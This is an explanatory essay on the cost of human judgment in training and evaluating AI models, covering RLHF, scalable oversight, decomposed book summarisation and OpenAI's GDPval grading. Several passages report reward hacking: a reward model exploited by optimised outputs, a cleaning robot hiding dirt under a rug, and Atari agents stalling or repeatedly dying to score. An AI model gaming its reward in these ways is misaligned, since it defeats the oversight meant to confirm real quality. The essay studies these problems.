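# The rising cost of human judgment as AI tasks grow longer and more expert

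## What a human judgment costs and when it becomes the limit

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. This alone does not make it follow instructions or tell the truth, so developers train it further, and much of this later training depends on people rating the model's outputs. People also judge the finished model to find out whether it is better than the previous one. When the outputs were paragraphs, each judgment took minutes. AI systems now write whole programs and carry out agent runs (attempts at a task in many steps, with tools such as a browser or a terminal), and a reviewer may need hours to judge the result. Some researchers and economists conclude that human judgment is becoming the limit on AI progress. Whether they are right depends on what a judgment costs, how many judgments developers need, and what "limit" means, since people use the word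 for at least three different claims.

### Where people judge model output

Developers turn to people because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, writing at the AI company DeepMind in 2018, explained that users understand the objective only implicitly. Users can still recognise a good result, and those judgments are enough to train a model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations, or sample answers for the model to imitate, for about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends to the model). Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. Ranking four outputs produces six preference comparisons, each a judgment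 of which of two outputs is better, and ranking nine produces 36.

OpenAI then trained a reward model on these rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. It is trained so that the gap between two outputs' scores matches the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the contractor prefers the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The language model then answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to produce answers with higher scores. No person labelled anything in this step. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

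The reward model lets a few tens of thousands of human judgments guide a large amount of training. But it only approximates those judgments, and a language model optimised hard against it can produce outputs that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore penalised InstructGPT for drifting far from the version trained on demonstrations. They also noted that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the newest model's outputs, so each round may need new judgments.

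People also judged the models' outputs in the final test, which used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

### The price of one judgment

Count as one judgment the human verdict on one output, or on one set of outputs ranked together, whether one rater reaches it or several raters each assess the same item and the developer pools their answers. The cost per judgment is then

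c = w × t × k + overhead

where w is hourly pay, t is the evaluation time in hours and k is the number of raters who look at each item. Overhead covers recruitment, training, software and quality control; for InstructGPT it included a screening test, written instructions for each task and a chat room where researchers answered questions. If a developer buys N judgments, the total bill is N × c.

An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons, with one rater per item and no overhead.

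| Invented example | Short answers | Long expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation time | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $100 |
| Cost per judgment | $0.33 | $200 |
| Rater hours | 833 | 100,000 |
| Total bill | about $16,700 | $10 million |

The total cost grows 600-fold because pay is 5 times higher and each evaluation takes 120 times longer. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need five months to rate the short answers and 50 years to rate the long work. Using three raters per item would triple the cost and the hours. Recruiting and training would probably also cost more per judgment, since a rater who needs two hours per item completes far fewer items.

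### One comparison, one bit

A two-way comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the outputs are. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, about robots that learn from people's choices between two movements. They expected each answer to provide less information as learning goes on. The formula for the information in a two-way answer shows why: H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the answers before the rater gives it. The answer carries exactly 1 bit at p = 0.5, but only 0.47 bits if the reward model already predicts it with 90% confidence.

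Disagreement among raters lowers the figure further. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, one rater's choice gives only about 0.15 bits of information about another's.

In the invented example, a dollar buys at most three bits when spent on one-minute comparisons and at most 0.005 bit when spent on two-hour ones. Machine-checked tasks also yield little information per attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts a pass-or-fail reward at no more than one bit, even when the attempt runs to a million tokens (words or fragments of words). The essay cautions against relying too heavily on such arithmetic because bits differ in value, and knowing whether a program works is worth more to its developer than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's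 blog comment.

Raters can also provide more than one bit per judgment if the developer asks for more. A ranking of nine outputs carries up to log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits. That is about two bits per output read, four times the half bit from comparing a pair, but the rater has to read all nine outputs. Marking errors suits long material better, since a longer text gives the rater more to mark. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) compared marking errors by type in a single long answer with giving preferences among four. Either task took workers about six minutes per question, and they agreed with each other more when they marked errors. Developers can therefore avoid the one-bit limit of pairwise comparison by choosing another format, but raters still need time to read the material.

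### The argument and its origin

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made an early version of this argument and introduced the term scalable oversight. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be "if the user spent a few hours looking at the result in detail". Nobody can spend a few hours on every training example, so the developer uses signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can then earn its reward by sweeping the mess under a rug.

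The proposed remedy was to use limited oversight more efficiently. The robot would see its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, perhaps choosing which ones, and would learn which easily measured signals predict the result of a thorough evaluation. RLHF has a similar structure, with the reward model providing the easily measured signal.

The meaning of the term has since shifted. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used it for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. These are different problems, because a larger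 budget can pay for the three days a reviewer needs to understand the work but can't help a reviewer who would never understand it. The cost problem is older, but has had less attention than its age would suggest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

In its present form the cost argument has four premises:

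1. AI outputs are getting longer.
2. Evaluation time grows with the length of the output.
3. Fewer people are qualified to judge the longer and more specialised work.
4. The number of judgments that developers need does not fall enough to compensate.

Few people dispute that AI outputs are getting longer. Evaluation plausibly takes longer too when a person has to read the output, but there are exceptions. A route through a maze, for example, can usually be judged by where it ends and how long it is. Qualified people are also scarce, and prices reflect this. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on testing AI models that grade other models' output, cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist's labels, on tasks that can take several hours each.

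The premise about the number of judgments is the weakest of the four. To cancel a 600-fold rise in c, N would have to fall 600-fold, from 50,000 comparisons to 83. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each. Developers can also choose their questions. Bıyık and colleagues select the comparison with the highest expected information, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) adds a stopping rule that weighs the information from the next question against its cost. The rule came close to the best achievable result in four simulated environments with simulated users. Those are small control and robotics problems, so the result is little evidence of how far N could fall for a language model.

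Final testing leaves less room to reduce the number of judgments, because detecting a small difference between models takes a large sample. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the number of judgments needed to tell two models apart as n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. The constant assumes the usual 5% significance level and 90% chance of detecting a real difference. About 21 judgments would be enough to detect InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 (δ = 0.35). A win rate of 56% takes about 731, and 55% takes more than 1,000, because halving δ quadruples the count. At the invented price of $200 per judgment, the test at 56% costs about $146,000, against about $240 at the price for short answers. The counts are best cases, since Lee discards ties and assumes that the judgments are independent. So even if training comes to need very few judgments,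 a developer making small improvements to a model that does long tasks still has to buy hundreds of expensive judgments to confirm each improvement, unless the test measures something other than human preference.

### Three meanings of "binding"

Economists call a constraint binding when loosening it would change the outcome. People who call human judgment the binding constraint on AI may mean any of three constraints, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

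When the cost per judgment rises, the budget for each item becomes the limit. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that a developer who must oversee many AI actions has to set an amount of human labour for each one, and that this amount determines how subtle a flaw reviewers can catch. If a careful review costs more than the budget allows, training can continue with shallower judgments, but quality suffers, and the damage may go unnoticed for some time.

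**The total bill rises relative to compute.** In this case, judgments take up so much of the training budget that their price limits how much training a developer can afford more than the price of chips does. A rise in c, the cost per judgment, does not establish this, because N, the number of judgments, may fall, or spending on compute may grow faster than the bill for judgments, which would then rise in dollars but fall as a share of the budget. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, claim that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. But they compare the total revenues of labelling companies with the cost of compute for final training runs alone, which leaves out earlier research runs and the cost of building data centres.

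**Qualified hours or calendar time run out.** More money then does not buy more judgments soon enough. The 100,000 hours in the invented example are a year's work for 50 specialists. If only ten people are qualified, the work takes five years, even at double the pay. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes a real shortage in languages with little digital text, where evaluators with the necessary deep linguistic and cultural competence are exceptionally scarce. Delay can be the limit even when there are enough people, because training that updates a model continuously works worse when labels arrive late.

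Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the supply claim to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall, so "human verification bandwidth" becomes the binding constraint on growth. They point out that the first popular AI products had output that people could check in seconds. However, they mainly discuss checking AI work in use, and a shortage of auditors for deployed agents need not slow the training of the next model.

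### The reply that judging is easier than doing

The usual answer to the rising cost of human judgment is that people can judge work much faster than they can produce it. Solving a large sudoku may take an hour, but checking the filled grid takes a minute or two. According to an AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, scalable oversight techniques are viable only if checking work is easier than producing it.

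The review ratio is the time spent evaluating a piece of work divided by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A ratio of 0.1 means that ten hours of work take one hour to judge, and a ratio above 1 means that judging the work takes longer than doing it. OpenAI's GDPval test, in which experts graded professional work, provides measured values.

A low ratio of evaluation time to task time makes judgments cheaper, but their cost still grows as tasks lengthen. If the ratio stays at 0.1 while tasks lengthen from ten minutes to 100 hours, evaluation time grows from one minute to ten hours. The reply is enough to refute the argument only if the ratio keeps falling about as fast as tasks lengthen, or faster if hourly pay is rising. That can happen when a short check is enough to judge the work, as in the maze. It seems much less likely for a legal brief or a research report, where any page may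 contain an error.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the judgment is correct. A reviewer who skims a 300-page report in ten minutes has an excellent review ratio but may miss an error. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, lead author of the 2018 DeepMind paper, argued that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not increase with AI progress. He expected RLHF to start failing once models pass that level.

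## From short video clips to whole books, 2017–2021

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on human judgments that took a few seconds each. Four years later, an OpenAI team that included two of the same researchers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, trained a model to summarise whole novels. Anyone judging such a summary against the book first had to read for more than 12 hours. The 2017 experiment took little human time because it needed few judgments, all of very short material. For books, the team had to make each judgment smaller, and the judges then missed some things that mattered.

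### Three to five seconds per comparison

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents (programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward) to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. The agents never saw the score. They learned the goal only from people, mostly contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. For each pair, they picked the better clip or marked the two as equally good or impossible to compare, which took three to five seconds on average. The researchers collected 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task.

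An agent of this kind may need thousands of hours of practice, so nobody could rate every move. The researchers instead trained a reward model on the comparisons, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. Unlike InstructGPT's, this reward model scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. The difference between two clips' totals predicts which one a person will prefer. One answer doesn't show which moment decided it, but over hundreds of answers, the moments that often appear in preferred clips get higher scores. The reward model can then score any moment of play, including those nobody has watched. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

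The agent practised while people compared clips and the reward model learned from their answers. To get more out of each question, the software trained several reward models and picked the pairs of clips on which their predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random. Collecting fresh judgments throughout training mattered more. When the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start, the agent found behaviour that scored well but that no person would have wanted. In Pong, a simple tennis game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A developer therefore has to keep paying for new judgments as the agent changes, although the researchers could collect them less often as training went on.

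On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the real score because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no score, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

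The researchers also found that raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so the team looked for the shortest clips for which evaluation time was roughly proportional to length. Earlier experiments had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each one took less than a tenth as long. Short clips work here because a second or two of movement usually shows whether a robot is upright and moving forward, but a reader is much less able to judge a summary of a novel from one page in the middle of the book.

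### When feedback cost about as much as compute

Christiano and colleagues claimed that there was already little to gain from reducing the number of judgments further, since compute cost about as much as feedback from non-experts. They calculated in a footnote that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in compute, because it took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics chip, which cost about $700 a month. Some 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage.

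In the cost formula, w is $7.25 an hour, t is 3.6 seconds and k is 1, so a judgment cost about 0.7 cents. The wage is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out recruiting and managing the contractors. Even so, human feedback was already the larger part of the total cost. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved $18 out of $61, or about 30%, which explains why the researchers saw diminishing returns.

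This balance depended on quick comparisons. If each had taken two minutes, 5,000 of them would have cost about $1,200, nearly 50 times as much as the compute.

### Rare events and the 110-day estimate

The number of judgments can also grow while the time per judgment stays the same. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied a case in which a person must prevent every catastrophic action while an agent learns. One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over.

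The catastrophes were artificial. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it meant the agent shooting its own barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders and reduced deaths in Road Runner by a factor of 50.

Saunders and colleagues express the time that the overseer spends as

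C = t × ρ × N_cat

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120. Multiplied together, they give about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

ρ was only 166 at first because an agent that is just starting to learn makes the mistake often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples for the classifier would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or 16 months for someone working 2,000 hours a year. For Montezuma's Revenge, a large game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the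 ledges it could fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

Both estimates are extrapolations, and the careful agent in the 110-day example is hypothetical. They still point to a problem that task length and expertise don't explain. In both versions of the Pong example, each observation takes 0.8 seconds and anyone could judge it. The human time needed rises 600-fold because a better agent fails less often, so people must watch far more behaviour to find each failure.

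Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways around this, such as agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, or software that calls the overseer only when the agent approaches danger. Such software must never miss a new kind of danger, though, and the Blocker did miss one. An early version for Road Runner worked well until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then discovered that it could earn more points by waiting in the top right corner to be killed and repeating the first level, and the Blocker didn't recognise the situation. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but didn't eliminate deaths.

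### Minutes per short text

Judging text takes longer than judging a clip because the rater has to read it and, usually, whatever it responds to. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used comparisons to train models that summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens, or a sentence or two. According to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's blog post about the project, about 80 contractors worked on it, all for an hourly wage. Before seeing the original post and choosing between two summaries, a contractor wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, to bring out ambiguities that a reader of the post might overlook.

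The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and the training data took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each comparison took about 1.9 to 4.6 minutes on average. These averages probably include some training and checking, but they suggest that comparing two very short summaries took perhaps 30 to 70 times as long as comparing two clips.

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per pair and compared more pairs, rather than having several contractors judge each one. Where three contractors had judged the same pair, their majority choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single contractor. Using three contractors for every pair to gain those five percentage points would have tripled the labour per pair. Their other results support the decision to collect more pairs, since the reward model generally got worse when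 they removed the answers that contractors were less sure about.

They also measured how far a larger model can make up for fewer judgments. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. By the end of the project, doubling the data again would have required about 65,000 more comparisons and thousands more hours of work, while a larger model needed only more compute. This is some evidence against the premise that the need for judgments won't fall, though it comes from one narrow task and datasets of 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons.

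Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for InstructGPT, which produced more comparisons per reading. The rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total, although comparisons from the same ranking contain overlapping information. The prompts covered many more kinds of task than the Reddit project did, but agreement didn't fall. Contractors who had produced none of the training data agreed with one another 77% of the time. So judging a wider range of work was manageable as long as the outputs stayed short.

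In its post on the Reddit project, OpenAI had already described the harder case, in which a model answers questions that people would need to do a lot of research to verify. Collecting enough evaluations would take a long time, so OpenAI proposed giving evaluators tools, possibly AI tools, to speed up their work.

### Twelve hours per book

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used human feedback to train models to summarise books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Contractors took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. Summarising one small part took 10 to 15 minutes, so a whole book took more than 50 times as long. The project's labelling time was enough for 100,000 small tasks but would have produced at most 2,000 summaries of whole books.

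At 13 hours per book, 2,000 summaries would take 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person. That would still have been a small dataset for the time, since Stiennon and colleagues had collected more than 30 times as many comparisons.

The team's timings can also be used to calculate review ratios. The passages here are the smallest pieces the team divided a book into, each around 600 tokens long.

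| | Reading the source | Writing a summary | Comparing two summaries | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, one comparison | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 0.62 |
| Passage, three comparisons after one reading | 0.8 minutes each | 4 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 0.35 |
| Whole book, one judgment | 12 hours | 1 hour | not measured | at least about 0.9 |

Judging a summary of a whole book takes nearly as long as writing one, because both require the same 12 hours of reading. This is an exception to the rule that checking work is much easier than doing it. The two times get even closer as the text grows, because reading takes up a larger share of each.

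But a person who has read a book can judge several summaries of it, which quickly lowers the review ratio. In Wu and colleagues' final test, at least six models each wrote three summaries of every book. If one reader rated 18 of them, the reading time would average 40 minutes per summary, and the review ratio would be around 0.05, not counting the time spent rating. The 50-fold difference therefore applies when a developer wants one new summary per book, and it overstates the time needed to compare many summaries of the same few books. Reusing one reading is harder when people write the summaries, because the team found it difficult to get contractors to write more than one distinct summary of a book.

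### Dividing the task

To avoid the 12 hours during training, Wu and colleagues used task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller tasks whose answers help with the whole. For books it works like this:

1. A simple program cuts the book into about 200 passages, where possible at chapter ends or blank lines.
2. The language model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees its own summaries of the preceding passages, which provide some context.
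3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the same model summarises the result. This leaves about 20 summaries for the whole book.
4. The program again joins up to eight summaries at a time and the model summarises those, until one summary remains. Most books need two of these further rounds.

Each round generally shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. The tasks are all similar, so a single model can do them, and the procedure works for a book of any length.

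People can supply training data at any point in this tree of tasks. The software picks a task and shows a contractor its input, either a passage of the book or a set of joined summaries. The contractor writes a summary of that input or chooses between two that the model has written. The researchers then train a reward model and use reinforcement learning, as in the earlier projects. Near the top of the tree, the contractor reads a few pages of the model's own summaries instead of the novel. Wu and colleagues say that having people write those lower summaries would have been prohibitively expensive.

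Once there were enough written summaries, collecting comparisons was a better use of time than writing more summaries. On passages from the openings of books, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly did better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and comparisons were about three times as fast to collect.

Training began with the opening passages of books, since judging a higher-level summary makes little sense while the summaries beneath it are poor. It then moved one level up and finally to the whole tree. The team was disappointed that the last step brought no improvement. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that joins them did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level, and the final model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. This could mean that training needs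 fewer costly judgments, since those on the start of a book carried over to the rest, or it may mean that the judgments higher up were too poor to teach the model much. Wu and colleagues found that contractors agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, and they could not rule out a bug.

### Errors that the summaries hide

The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two contractors read each book, each wrote a summary, and both rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Some of the human summaries got the same scores, and according to the paper's abstract, the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of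 events.

Decomposition did not shorten this test. Forty books with two readers each, at 12 hours per reading, come to at least 960 hours, before any writing or rating. In training, the AI-written summaries cut the time for a judgment from half a day to about a quarter of an hour, but only because contractors answered a different question, whether a summary was faithful to the text in front of them. Higher up the tree, that text was itself a summary that might be wrong, so a contractor could give a high score to an accurate summary of a false statement. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than the outputs of any of the separate tasks, as one would expect if errors accumulate from level to level.

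Some of these errors come from passages that make sense only in context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. Anyone checking the next level up would have read about a proposal and had no reason to doubt it.

Omissions are harder still to notice, because the joined summaries don't show what is missing. A detail in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter explains it. Love or resentment may build up through small signs, none important enough to include in a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Someone who knows who Obama is would notice that without opening the book, but with an unknown novel, only someone who had read it could tell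 that the summary left out the central event.

Wu and colleagues describe a version that might catch more of these errors. Contractors would judge each summary against the part of the book it covers, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and checking the original when something seemed contradictory or confusing. The team did not build it because the language models of the time could process only 2,048 tokens at once and because it would have made the contractors' work harder. Checking the original would also have used up some of the time that decomposition saved, and it would mostly have helped with errors that look suspicious, unlike the marriage proposal.

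## Experts grading professional work in OpenAI's GDPval test

For its 2025 test, GDPval, OpenAI paid professionals to judge whole pieces of work with all the source material in front of them. Wu and colleagues had avoided this kind of review when training their book summariser. The tasks came from ordinary computer-based jobs and included drafting a legal brief and writing a nursing care plan. OpenAI timed the reviews and estimated how long a professional needs to do each task, so GDPval gives a review ratio for dozens of occupations.

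### Tasks and graders

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then the mostly digital occupations in each sector with the highest total earnings. The occupations include lawyers, accountants, registered nurses and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a deliverable, which is the finished document or other product. At least three people reviewed every task before it entered the test.

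OpenAI used a "gold" subset of 220 tasks for grading, with five from each occupation. Graders from the task's occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, some by models and some by people. They ranked the deliverables and wrote down their reasons. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders assessed each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

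Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original test, matching or beating the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons.

### Review time and production time

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. A professional took 404 minutes to produce the deliverable. Using the median US wage for each occupation, Patwardhan and colleagues valued the grading at $86 and the work at $361.

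The review ratio is 109/404, or about 27%. It was between 35% and 62% for the book passages in Wu and colleagues' project, and about 90% for a single summary of a whole book. So professional work was relatively quick to judge, but each comparison still cost about 12,000 times as much as comparing two video clips did in 2017.

The 27% is approximate. Software timed the reviews, but the task writers reported their own production times. Other experts checked these figures and corrected errors, though the writers may still have estimated too high or too low. The paper's table of task characteristics also gives a different mean for the gold subset, 9.49 hours (569 minutes) rather than 404 minutes, without explaining the difference. Using the longer time lowers the ratio to 19%.

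The graders' job also differed from an ordinary review at work. They had to read unfamiliar reference files, compare at least two deliverables and justify their choice in writing. A manager checking one draft from a project she already knows would probably be faster. But the graders only had to decide which deliverable was better. A lawyer about to sign a brief has to find any error that could lose the case, which may take longer than choosing between two briefs.

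Median wages, at about $47 an hour or $86 for a 109-minute review, understate the price of these reviews because OpenAI recruited unusually experienced people, who probably cost more on the open market. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in the 2026 conference version of *GDPval*, report a minimum rate of $40 an hour and say that pay varied with occupation and experience. At $100 an hour, a first review would cost $182, but the review ratio would stay the same.

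The ratio of the two costs, $86 to $361, is 24%, slightly lower than the 27% ratio of the two times. This implies that reviews tended to take a smaller share of production time in the better-paid occupations. The reply that judging is easier than doing depends on whether the share also shrinks as tasks get longer. Patwardhan and colleagues don't break down review times by task length, though they do so for the models' win rates and find that models do best on tasks of under two hours. If the ratio stayed at 27%, the longest gold task, at 100 hours, would take 27 hours to review.

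### The cost of grading one model

If each of the 1,980 comparisons took the first-time average of 109 minutes, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Having professionals produce all 220 deliverables once would cost about $79,000. Grading would cost more than twice as much because each deliverable gets nine reviews, although a single review costs much less than doing the task.

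In the cost formula, w is $47, t is 1.8 hours and k is 3, so a judgment of one output pooled from three graders costs about $258 before overhead, or 71% of the price of the human deliverable.

The 3,600 hours are an upper estimate because the average covers only the first time an expert graded a given task. An expert who graded the task again already knew the request and the reference files. With seven models and three attempts each, experts had many chances to reuse what they had read, and they could also rank more than two deliverables at a time. Patwardhan and colleagues say elsewhere that the average comparison took "over an hour". At exactly one hour each, the total would be 1,980 hours and about $94,000. The dollar figure is less certain than the hours, since it would return to $178,000 if graders were paid $90 an hour.

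Even with this many comparisons, the measurement is fairly coarse. By Lee's formula for the number of judgments needed, 1,980 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish a win rate of about 54% from an even result. But the nine comparisons on each task are not independent. If all nine always agreed, they would count as one, leaving 220 separate pieces of evidence, enough to detect a win rate of 61%. The true threshold is between 54% and 61%. Adding tasks would therefore usually improve the measurement more than adding graders to each task, but someone has to write the new tasks.

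The cost of GDPval's comparisons also gives a rough idea of what training on such work would cost. OpenAI collected rankings for some 33,000 prompts when it trained InstructGPT. One GDPval comparison for each of 33,000 tasks would take about 60,000 hours and cost $2.8 million at median wages. Spread over 44 occupations, that is about 1,400 hours each, less than a year's work for one person. These figures don't suggest a shortage of money or qualified people at that scale, even though OpenAI accepted only about a tenth of its applicants. Writing the tasks would cost extra, and a developer that wanted millions of comparisons, or comparisons of much longer work, would pay far more.

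### When a review costs more than it saves

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated whether a professional saves time by letting a model try a task first. In their "try once, then fix it" scenario, the professional reviews the model's deliverable and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task personally. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the time the professional needs to do the task, and w is the chance that the deliverable is good enough. (In this formula w is a probability, not a wage.) The researchers used the model's win rate against the human deliverable for w.

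The model saves time when T is less than H, which requires the win rate w to exceed (M + R)/H. Since the models took only a few minutes, the break-even win rate is close to the review ratio, R/H, so a model has to win at least 27% of the time to be worth trying.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one attempt and a review | Speed-up with unlimited attempts and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
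| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

These results from Patwardhan and colleagues are consistent with the break-even. With GPT-4o, the professional spends 109 minutes on the review and, seven times out of eight, another 404 minutes doing the task themselves. Including about a minute for the model, the average is 464 minutes, which is longer than the 404 minutes the task takes without it. With GPT-5, the average is 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With o4-mini, which is just above the break-even, the professional saves almost no time.

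Reviewing takes away nearly all of the models' speed advantage. GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times as fast as a person, but even if every deliverable were good enough, a professional would still have to spend 109 minutes checking each one, so the speed-up could not exceed 3.6x. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe the same limit for the economy as a whole.

The last column assumes the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. GPT-4o would need eight attempts on average, and reviewing them would take 14.5 hours, for a task that takes less than seven hours to do. The calculation applies the average win rate to every attempt, so it could underestimate the review time if a model fails some tasks every time. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error that makes the estimate too high, since a professional can improve the prompt after a failure and gets faster at reviewing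 the same task.

The formula also undervalues the deliverables that lose, because it counts them as worthless. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables, the most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human version. A professional could often correct such a draft faster than starting again. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred the model's deliverable. But the formula also leaves out the harm from serious errors that the reviewer misses. The experts rated about 3% of the losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. Graders had already rejected all of these, so the 3% doesn't measure how many dangerous deliverables pass a review.

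### The automated grader

Because expert grading is expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 and released it publicly. The grader receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric (a written list of criteria for the task), then picks the better deliverable. Experts wrote the rubrics and others from the same occupation reviewed them, so the grader still requires human work, but only once per task.

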